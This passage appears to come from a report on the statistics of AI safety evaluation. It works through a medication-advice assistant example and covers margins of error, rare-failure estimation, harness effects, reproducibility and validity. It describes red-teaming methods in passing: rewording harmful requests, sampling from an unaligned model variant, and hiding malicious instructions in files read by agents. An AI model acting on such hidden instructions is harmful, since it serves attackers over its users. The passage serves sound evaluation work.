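The answers are not independent, because the ten wordings of a situation share the same medicine and the same danger. If the assistant doesn't know that two drugs interact, it may fail on all ten. Let *m* be the number of wordings per situation and ρ the correlation between answers within a situation. Averaging *m* independent answers would divide the variance by *m*, but correlated answers partly repeat each other, so the variance is larger by a factor called the *design effect*:

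design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 182 independent ones (1,000 / 5.5). The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 5.5, to 3.2 points.

Correcting for the judge's errors widens the margin of error again. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected rate was 2.6%. The formula includes a division by 0.77, which applies to the margin as well.

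| Correlation within a situation | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin on the flagged 5% | Margin on the corrected 2.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 3.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 4.3 points | 5.5 points |

At a correlation of 0.5, the corrected interval runs from below zero, which is impossible for a rate, to 6.7%. The Wilson interval, which suits low rates better, runs from 0 to about 8% with the effective sample of 182. Both intervals include the 2% target, so the operator can't conclude that the assistant has met or missed it.

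These intervals still treat the judge's error rates as known. Suppose the pharmacists estimated the specificity from 300 independent safe answers, of which the judge wrongly flagged nine. The uncertainty in the specificity alone widens the margin from 4.1 to about 4.8 points. Uncertainty in the sensitivity adds very little, because so few answers are unsafe. Britain's AI Security Institute proposes a Bayesian model that estimates the judge's quality and the assistant's performance together, so that one interval includes the uncertainty in both.

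The operator can calculate the correlation from the labels by using *clustered standard errors*, which Miller recommends. If the 50 flags come from five situations that fail in every wording, the clustered margin on the flagged rate is 4.3 points. If they come from fifty situations that fail once each, it is 1.0 point. A report that gave only the total number of flags would not show this difference.

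Miller's calculations on Anthropic models show that clustering matters in practice. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large. MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, resembles the medication test most closely. Its ratio of 1.9 implies a correlation of about 0.28 within groups of ten. The value of 0.5 in the constructed example is therefore plausible but perhaps high, though results on mathematics problems cannot establish the correlation for drug advice.

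More wordings would help the operator very little. At a correlation of 0.5, writing 100 wordings per situation instead of 10 would raise the number of questions from 1,000 to 10,000, but the effective sample would grow only from 182 to 198. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over 500 situations with two wordings each would cut the margin on the flagged rate from 3.2 to about 1.7 points.

### Small samples

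The simple margin relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this margin works for small benchmarks. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true scores, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the simple margin's nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions the rate was lower. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also contained the true score less often than they should.

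Safety tests are harder for this method than the average suggests. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true scores evenly from 0 to 1, but rates of unsafe behavior tend to lie near 0, where the method is unreliable. If a model fails 1% of the time and answers 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that it fails none of them. The simple formula then gives 0% plus or minus 0, which implies no uncertainty and excludes the true rate of 1%.

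For a single rate from independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which are easy to calculate. A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a statement of which rates seem plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior and *f* failures in *n* answers, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + *f*, 1 + *n* − *f*) distribution. For 40 independent questions about lithium with no failures, this interval extends to 8.6% and the Wilson interval to 8.8%.

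Accurate intervals are harder to calculate when questions are clustered. In the small simulated tests, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) extends the Bayesian approach to data with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions, questions within topics and topics within domains. Its model uses results from related groups to estimate each group, which makes estimates more stable for groups with fewer than 20 results. For example, results on other blood-thinning drugs could inform the estimate for warfarin. But if warfarin is unusually dangerous, those results could pull its estimate down towards those of the safer drugs. Luettgau and colleagues also acknowledge that users must choose a prior and run demanding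 checks on the fit. An operator with no statistician would do better to report wide Wilson intervals than estimates from an unchecked hierarchical model.

### When the test finds no failures

Suppose a later version of the assistant gives no unsafe answers in 1,000 independent trials. If its true unsafe rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the assistant would still give 3,000 unsafe answers in a million. After *n* trials with no unsafe answers, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

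| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 474,000 trials. Labelling is also an obstacle, because a judge with a specificity of 0.97 would wrongly flag about 9,000 of 300,000 safe answers, and the pharmacists would have to read them all before anyone could conclude that the run had no failures.

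Clustering also weakens the bound. If the 1,000 safe answers come from 100 situations, the effective sample size may be anywhere from 100 to 1,000, so the bound lies between 0.3% and 3%. The labels cannot narrow this range, because a sample with no failures cannot show whether failures cluster.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate rare failures without running hundreds of thousands of trials. The same prompt can draw a harmful answer on some attempts and a refusal on others, and the paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. These probabilities differ between prompts even when every sampled answer is harmless, and the largest ones show how close the model is to failing.

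The method measures the probability for each test prompt and takes the ten riskiest prompts. It then fits a line that relates a transformed probability, −log(−log *p*), to the logarithm of the share of prompts that are at least as risky. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts. For example, if the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

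Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In forecasts of the riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption, and so would patients who ask about a newly approved drug. The line also depends on just ten prompts, which may not reach the part of the tail where the pattern holds. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little compute, and none extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. A forecast that may be wrong by a factor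 of ten is too imprecise for a 2% target, but it could warn an operator that a model with no failures in testing is likely to fail at scale.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed to measure the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer, choosing the most probable word at each step, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Some of this could be judge error, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag on 63% of the requests. However, Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% in the same number of attempts, so judge error can explain most of the 74.0% only if the judge is much less reliable on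 Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

Their faster method is *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated risk = average of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x* under the original) / *P*(*x* under the unsafe version)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and got matching results.

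The method needs the model's weights, which an operator who rents a model from a supplier doesn't have. It can also fail if the unsafe version rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few such answers in the sample are then weighted so heavily that the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original without a second model, repeatedly shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to turn harmful.

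A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Bounding the risk to the public therefore requires sampling many wordings as well as many answers.

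### Comparing two assistants

An operator choosing between two suppliers can ask both assistants the same questions, which gives a more precise comparison than two separate tests. Some questions are hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the analyst looks at the difference on each question. The variance of the difference between average scores *A* and *B* is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

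so the more the two assistants fail on the same questions, the smaller it becomes.

Suppose the judge flags 50 of assistant A's answers and 35 of B's, a difference of 1.5 points. An analyst who treats the two results as unrelated gets a margin of 1.8 points and cannot conclude that the assistants differ. But suppose 30 of the questions are flagged for both assistants, leaving 20 flagged only for A and 5 only for B. The paired margin is then 1.0 point, which is small enough to conclude that B has the lower flagged rate. *McNemar's test* uses only the 25 questions on which the assistants differ. It gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 20 to 5, which is 0.4%.

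This calculation again treats questions as independent. If the differences had a design effect of 3 because some questions share a situation, the margin would grow to 1.7 points and the advantage would no longer be clear. Pairing also cannot remove a judge's bias against one assistant, and Fiedler's experiments showed that such bias is a real danger.

Comparing many assistants raises the chance of a false alarm. If the operator makes 20 independent comparisons between equally safe assistants and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. *Holm's procedure* limits this overall chance to 5%. With 36 comparisons, the smallest *p*-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistants were equally safe) must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure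 is more lenient and limits the expected share of findings that are false.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after the correction, though each would have passed an ordinary 5% test on its own. Chandrahas had only the total scores and could not pair the models' answers to each question, which probably made the test too cautious. He also could not tell whether all nine scores came from the same test procedure, and a statistical correction cannot remove the effect of different procedures.

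Luettgau and colleagues argue that a single hierarchical model makes such corrections unnecessary, because it estimates all the differences together and pulls extreme ones towards the average. This works only as well as the model fits. Holm's procedure needs no model of how the systems are related, but it does require counting every comparison made. If an operator tries 20 versions of the assistant and reports only the best, the ordinary interval doesn't account for that selection. Retesting the chosen version on new questions would give a fairer estimate.

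The operator doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons if it releases the assistant only after showing, at 95% confidence, that every type of harm is below its limit. If a harm is really above its limit, the assistant can be released only if the test for that harm wrongly passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A correction would make each test stricter than it needs to be to keep the chance of a wrong release within 5%.

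### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals describe random variation under assumptions about the questions, the judge and the model. NIST still lists how to identify and communicate other sources of uncertainty among its open questions, and NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results from its guidance.

Faulty questions are one source of error that the formula leaves out. If ten of the operator's 100 situations lack a fact that a pharmacist would need, the labels on 100 answers mean little, but the formula counts those answers like any others. A GLMM can help to find such questions. NIST's estimates of question difficulty were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that GPQA-Diamond's writers had assigned. This suggests that people and models struggle with different questions, or that some of the difficulty labels are wrong, but the statistics cannot show which explanation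 is right.

The interval does not account for measuring the wrong construct, so a judge that only detects missing referrals can still produce a rate with a very small margin of error. It also does not account for a change of setting. If the operator tests the assistant on typed questions from adults and then opens it to parents asking about their children, the interval still describes only the results for the adults' questions.

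A larger test doesn't reduce any of these errors. With 10,000 independent questions, the margin on the flagged rate would fall to 0.4 points, but a mistake about the judge's specificity would distort the corrected rate just as much.

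## Getting the same result twice

The operator's margin of error assumes that runs of the test differ only by chance. But the supplier may update the model, a colleague may edit the assistant's instructions, and a second team will use its own software. Some of these changes make the assistant safer or more dangerous, while others affect only the measurement, and the flagged rate alone can't show which has happened.

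### What can change between two runs

For the medication test, the main sources of variation are these.

| What can change | How it could move the flagged rate | How to hold or record it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier updates the model but keeps its name | Request a dated version and record it |
| Provider | Another company runs the same model with different limits | Use one provider and record its known settings |
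| Sampling settings | More randomness brings out unusual answers | Fix the settings and record them, including defaults |
| Numerical non-determinism | A rounding difference changes a word | Repeat the run and report the spread |
| System prompt (the assistant's standing instructions) | A new line about seeing a doctor alters many answers | Store the full text under a version number |
| Harness | It cuts off long answers or drops earlier text | Store the code and its version |
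| Tools | The drug database returns different data | Freeze a copy, or log every response |
| Judge version | A new judge draws the line elsewhere | Fix the version and keep every verdict |
| Item order | Earlier questions influence later ones | Start a new conversation for each question, or record the order |
| Date | Web pages, server load and official drug advice change | Record when the run started and ended |

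The choice of provider is easy to overlook. NAAIMES warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. It suggests first doing a small trial run to check whether the scores roughly match those the developer published.

Numerical non-determinism is harder to control. Identical questions often get different answers even when the *temperature*, the setting for how randomly a model picks its next word, is zero and the model should always pick the most probable word. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Inside a language model, the order of the sums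 can depend on how many requests the server is processing at once. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

To repeat the test, a second team needs a record of these conditions as well as the operator's report. Most of the minimum record below follows NAAIMES's advice.

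- The model version, the provider, the dates, and whether the model's safeguards were on.
- Every question, the system prompt and the order of the items.
- The sampling settings, the limits on length and reasoning, and the number of attempts per question.
- The harness and tools, with the *commit hash*, a code that identifies one exact version of the software.
- The judge's version and instructions, and the rule for combining several attempts into one result.
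- Complete logs of the answers and verdicts, labelled as a trial run or the final run.

The second team can use this record for three checks that take very different amounts of work. It can recalculate the rate from the stored verdicts, which takes almost no effort and catches arithmetic mistakes. It can also have its own judge relabel the stored answers, or put all the questions to the assistant again. If the operator wants to keep the questions out of future training data, it can share the record in confidence instead of publishing it.

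### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on one and 99.9% on the other.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. In the table below, reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

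| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, so the harness alone doesn't explain the 37.2-point gap between them. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points on the Standard harness but less than one on the Provider Adapter harness. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one setting depends on another. A tester who varied the effort only on the Provider Adapter harness would have concluded that effort hardly matters.

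OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both features together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI benefits from high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show a similar effect.

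People soon compare scores that came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra had scored 62.7%.

OpenAI recommends running evaluations with the settings of its own products, because these best match real use. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing developers, and now reports both results. Both are right, but for different purposes. NAAIMES's advice suits both purposes. It asks evaluators to always score outputs in the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

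For a safety decision, the harness should usually match what users or attackers will have. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon could make the model look harmless if the harness keeps deleting the model's reasoning. The medication assistant could look more dangerous than it is if the harness leaves out its drug database.

### Variation when nothing changes

Results also vary when every setting stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The Princeton University team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 tasks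 because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team also tested the agents with five rewordings of the instructions, with deliberate faults such as failing tools, and with changed data formats. They calculated twelve metrics from the results. Four measure consistency between attempts, three measure how much performance changes when conditions change, three compare the agent's stated confidence with its success, and two measure how often it breaks rules and how badly.

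Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the study, with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The conference paper extends the analysis to models from mid-2026 and corrects a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency that an earlier preprint had given. The corrected formula is

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

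where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts have the same outcome, 0.36 if four of five succeed and 0.04 if three do. Suppose two agents both succeed in 70% of attempts. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks scores 1, and an engineer can go through the other 30% and look for the cause. An agent with a 70% chance on every task would score 0.16 over very many attempts. With only five attempts, luck raises its expected score to about 0.33, so scores from studies with different numbers of attempts aren't comparable.

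Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures and format changes well, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed.

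Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could and attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so part of their variation may come from random sampling. Web pages could also have changed between attempts at GAIA tasks. The study covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and the researchers acknowledge that other harnesses could give quite different results.

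Two of the metrics need care in a safety test. The metric for rewordings divides average accuracy on the reworded tasks by average accuracy on the originals, so a rewording that breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others appears to have no effect. Outcome consistency is close to 1 whenever failures are rare. If every answer in the medication test had an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, outcome consistency would be 0.92, even though nobody could predict which answers would fail. The operator would learn more by checking how many of the answers flagged in one run are flagged again in the next.

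### A repeat study

A repeat study measures how much results vary when the same evaluation is repeated, so that readers can tell whether a later difference is larger than that variation. Several teams each follow the same written procedure several times, and an analyst separates the variance within teams from the variance between them. Suppose three outside teams join the medication operator, and each of the four runs the same 1,000 questions three times.

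| Team | Flags in three runs | Average | Variance within the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 50, 47, 53 | 50 | 9 |
| University | 31, 37, 34 | 34 | 9 |
| Regulator | 51, 42, 45 | 46 | 21 |
| Consultancy | 60, 65, 55 | 60 | 25 |

The variance within teams is 16, the average of the last column. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 4 flags, or 0.4 percentage points.

The variance of the four team averages is 115.7. The within-team variance of 16 contributes 16/3, or 5.3, of that, because each average covers three runs. The variance between teams is therefore about 110.3. Single results from different teams include both kinds of variation, so their total variance is 110.3 + 16 = 126.3, and their standard deviation is 11.2 flags, or 1.1 points.

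The difference between two independent results with standard deviation *s* has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, and 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or about 2.8*s*. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, uses this factor of 2.8 to set two limits:

- repeatability limit = 2.8 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 points, for two runs by the same team;
- reproducibility limit = 2.8 × 1.1 ≈ 3.1 points, for single runs by two different teams.

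If the operator's flagged rate falls from 5.0% to 4.2% after an update, the fall is within the repeatability limit and isn't good evidence of an improvement. If an outside team then gets 2.5%, the two teams' results don't conflict, because they differ by less than the reproducibility limit of 3.1 points. That limit is larger than the 2% target itself, so results from different teams are of little use for checking whether the assistant meets the target. More runs wouldn't help much, since having each team report the average of three would only lower the limit to 3.0 points.

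More teams would help estimate the limit more precisely, because four teams give a very rough estimate of the spread between them. The standard deviation of their averages is about 1.1 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.0, assuming the averages are normally distributed. Both limits apply only to these 1,000 questions, and new questions would add sampling error.

The teams can find the cause by swapping parts of the test. If the university's judge flags about 34 of the operator's stored answers, the gap between those two teams comes from their judges. If it flags about 50, the gap probably comes from the harness or the settings. The gap may also come from one group of questions, such as those about emergencies. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends splitting the variance for a similar reason, to check whether an apparent difference between agents is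 really an interaction between agents and tasks.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes have started to test AI models together. NAAIMES, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), began with a pilot led by the US, British and Singaporean institutes. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a later exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A third exercise tested agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats it mainly as a study of method.

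One strand of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated 156 English tasks into eight other languages. Some tasks directly asked an agent to do something harmful, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent had to read. Singapore ran the main tests on two models. Two other models judged the results, and people in the participating countries also labelled them.

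Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Some disagreements were about the task. In one case, the judges classed a user's request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. Other disagreements were about the agent's behaviour. When an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges marked it as a pass. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin Chinese both judges were stricter.

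Seah and colleagues report that human annotators sometimes judged the same behaviour differently, and that some forced a pass or fail on cases that others marked as impossible to assess. Each institute labelled between one and three languages, so a difference between two languages may partly reflect different annotators. Translation errors also made some tools fail. The main results come from one run for each model and language, so the effects of these problems can't be separated from chance.

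South Korea's institute tested one model five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant change in the average pass rate. For the openly malicious tasks, a pass meant an outright refusal, so this is some evidence that temperature doesn't greatly affect refusals in that model. But a steady average can hide changes in individual tasks, and Seah and colleagues saw agents comply with one request and refuse a similar one for no clear reason. Rewording a request can matter far more than changing the temperature, as Angell and colleagues showed. A test of refusals therefore needs several wordings of each request as well as several runs.

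In the other strand, on cybersecurity, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two models on two sets of hacking exercises, with ten attempts per task, and then split up the work of testing different settings. On the 79 tasks in the Intercode benchmark, one model was inconsistent on 45 (57%), solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model was inconsistent on 39 (49%). The uncertainty in the average success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

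Most of the variations had little effect. Changing the agent's instructions made no significant difference, nor did removing individual tools. Higher temperatures reduced one model's success but not the other's, perhaps because the second model's settings already excluded improbable words. Doubling one model's text allowance barely helped, even though the model had run out of text in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark.

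These results seem to conflict with the very large harness effect on ARC-AGI-3. The difference is probably that these agents had substitutes for the tools they lost. Python and Bash, the two main tools, can do many of the same jobs, so losing one mattered little, whereas a model on the ARC-AGI-3 harness had only brief notes to replace its lost reasoning. Testers can't tell in advance whether a change will have a large effect, so they have to try it on a small set of items.

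### What the guidance asks for

NIST published its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST developed the draft alongside the network's work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February, after a meeting in San Diego the previous December. NAAIMES's best-practice document followed in July and still cites NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft. NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

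NAAIMES asks evaluators to run several trials per item and record how many. It also asks them to adjust prompts and settings on separate items from those used for the final result. Otherwise the settings may suit those particular items, and the result won't repeat on new ones. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test.

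The medication operator should divide its questions by situation, because the ten wordings of one drug interaction would otherwise end up in both the tuning set and the final test. Splitting the 100 situations would leave only 20 to 30 for the final test. Testing on 25 situations instead of 100 doubles the margin of error, so the operator would do better to write new situations for tuning and keep all 100 for the final test. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb.

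Princeton University's comment on the NIST draft is mostly about repetition. The researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also ask evaluators to report how each task's result varies between runs, which would show whether an agent always fails the same tasks. They are recommending their own framework, but the cyber exercise supports them, since about half the Intercode tasks could succeed on one run and fail on another.

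Cost is still a fair objection to repeated runs. Five runs of the medication test would require generating and judging 5,000 answers, and repetition doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of situations. The operator could run the full test three times at the start to measure the spread in scores, then spend most of its later budget on new situations. It would need to measure the spread again after a major change to the assistant.

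The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, and 17 other groups argue in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the most consequential choice is what to measure, and that the draft doesn't explain how to test for discrimination. When NFHA tested how language models recommend houses, manual checks found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. Repeating the test would not have exposed a faulty template, because the same fault would be present in every run. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate evaluation domain.

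Both documents are voluntary guidance. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers that sign it take on commitments. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security Chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result generally has *internal validity* if it isn't caused by a flaw in the test, and *external validity* if it carries over to real conditions. A developer could support a claim of reproducibility with a complete record and a repeat study, but internal and external validity need separate evidence. For instance, a simple shared harness makes a test easier to reproduce even if no real user would use the model that way.

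### Changing the method

Any test that runs for years will eventually need a new judge, harness or set of questions. ISO/IEC's advice about running the old and new methods in parallel applies at that point.

METR did something close to this in January 2026, when it moved its time-horizon test to a larger set of tasks and new software. It remeasured existing models, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. The model was the same, so the 31-minute (11%) increase came from the new method and chance. If METR had kept the old figure, anyone comparing it with a newer model's result would have mistaken part of the difference for progress. But METR changed the tasks and the software together, so the two estimates alone aren't enough to work out how much each change contributed.

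The medication operator can separate such effects by changing one part at a time. Suppose it wants to replace its judge and has the old and new judges label the same 1,000 stored answers. The old judge flags 50 and the new one flags 38, with 30 answers flagged by both. Subtracting 1.2 percentage points from every earlier result could be wrong, because the difference between the judges may not be constant. If the new judge mainly stopped flagging answers that omit a referral to a doctor, the right correction depends on how often each version of the assistant omitted it. The operator can avoid assuming a constant difference by having the new judge relabel the stored answers from earlier versions. Pharmacists should also read the 28 answers on which the judges disagree to determine which judge is right.

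A new harness is harder to handle because it may change the answers themselves. The operator then has to rerun the old version of the assistant on the new harness, which is possible only while the supplier still offers that version. Suppliers can also withdraw judge models. NFHA identifies the possible retirement of its judge model as a significant operational risk and recommends a written plan for replacing it. For the medication test, the plan could include a set of answers that pharmacists have already labelled. If the old judge is withdrawn without warning, the operator can still measure the new judge's sensitivity and specificity on those answers.

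## Checking that the metric tracks safety

Repeating the medication test can't show whether the flagged rate measures unsafe advice or missing referrals to a doctor. To find out, the operator has to compare the rate with evidence from outside the test.

### Kinds of validity evidence

Psychologists faced this problem with traits such as anxiety. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to validate a test when there is no agreed criterion to check it against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies their idea to AI and describes two ways a measure can be invalid. *Construct under-representation* means that the measure covers only part of the construct (the property it is meant to measure), as the medication test would if it included no emergencies. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something outside the construct affects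 the score, such as a judge's preference for fluent answers.

In 1989, Samuel Messick argued that validation should also consider the consequences of using a score. In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this tradition into research on the fairness of computer systems. Recent AI frameworks sort the evidence in much the same way. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) covers the first four rows below. A 2025 framework by Salaudeen and colleagues adds the last row and a check on whether findings carry over to other settings.

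| Evidence | What it should establish | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the whole construct and little else | Experts compare the items with their own list of dangers |
| Convergent | The score agrees with other measures of the same property | Test the same systems in two different ways |
| Discriminant | The score doesn't follow properties it should not measure | Correlate it with those properties |
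| Predictive | The score forecasts later outcomes | Record it before release and compare it with what happens in use |
| Consequential | Using the score does more good than harm | Track the decisions and side effects that follow |

For content evidence, the operator can ask pharmacists who have not seen the 100 situations to list the medication questions most likely to end in injury, then check how many are in the test. The review should also cover the rubric. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a benchmark of 1,100 medical consultation tasks with 12,747 expert annotations, in which omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors by AI systems. A rubric that covered only false statements would have missed most of those errors. The operator's definition does include two kinds of omission, failing to mention an interaction and failing to send someone to urgent care.

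Not every construct allows all five checks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the framework by Salaudeen and colleagues but leaves out comparison with a validated standard, because none exists for the constructs it reviews. It also leaves out consequences, on the grounds that they concern how people use an evaluation and not whether its claims are true. Leaving them out is reasonable for a literature review but harder for an operator to justify, because engineers who make the assistant refuse difficult questions to meet a 2% target may leave patients worse off, even if the unsafe rate is accurate.

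### Agreement between safety benchmarks

Convergent and discriminant evidence come from correlations. *Spearman's rank correlation* is 1 if two tests put the systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods. Two measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ, and more closely than measures of different traits that share a method.

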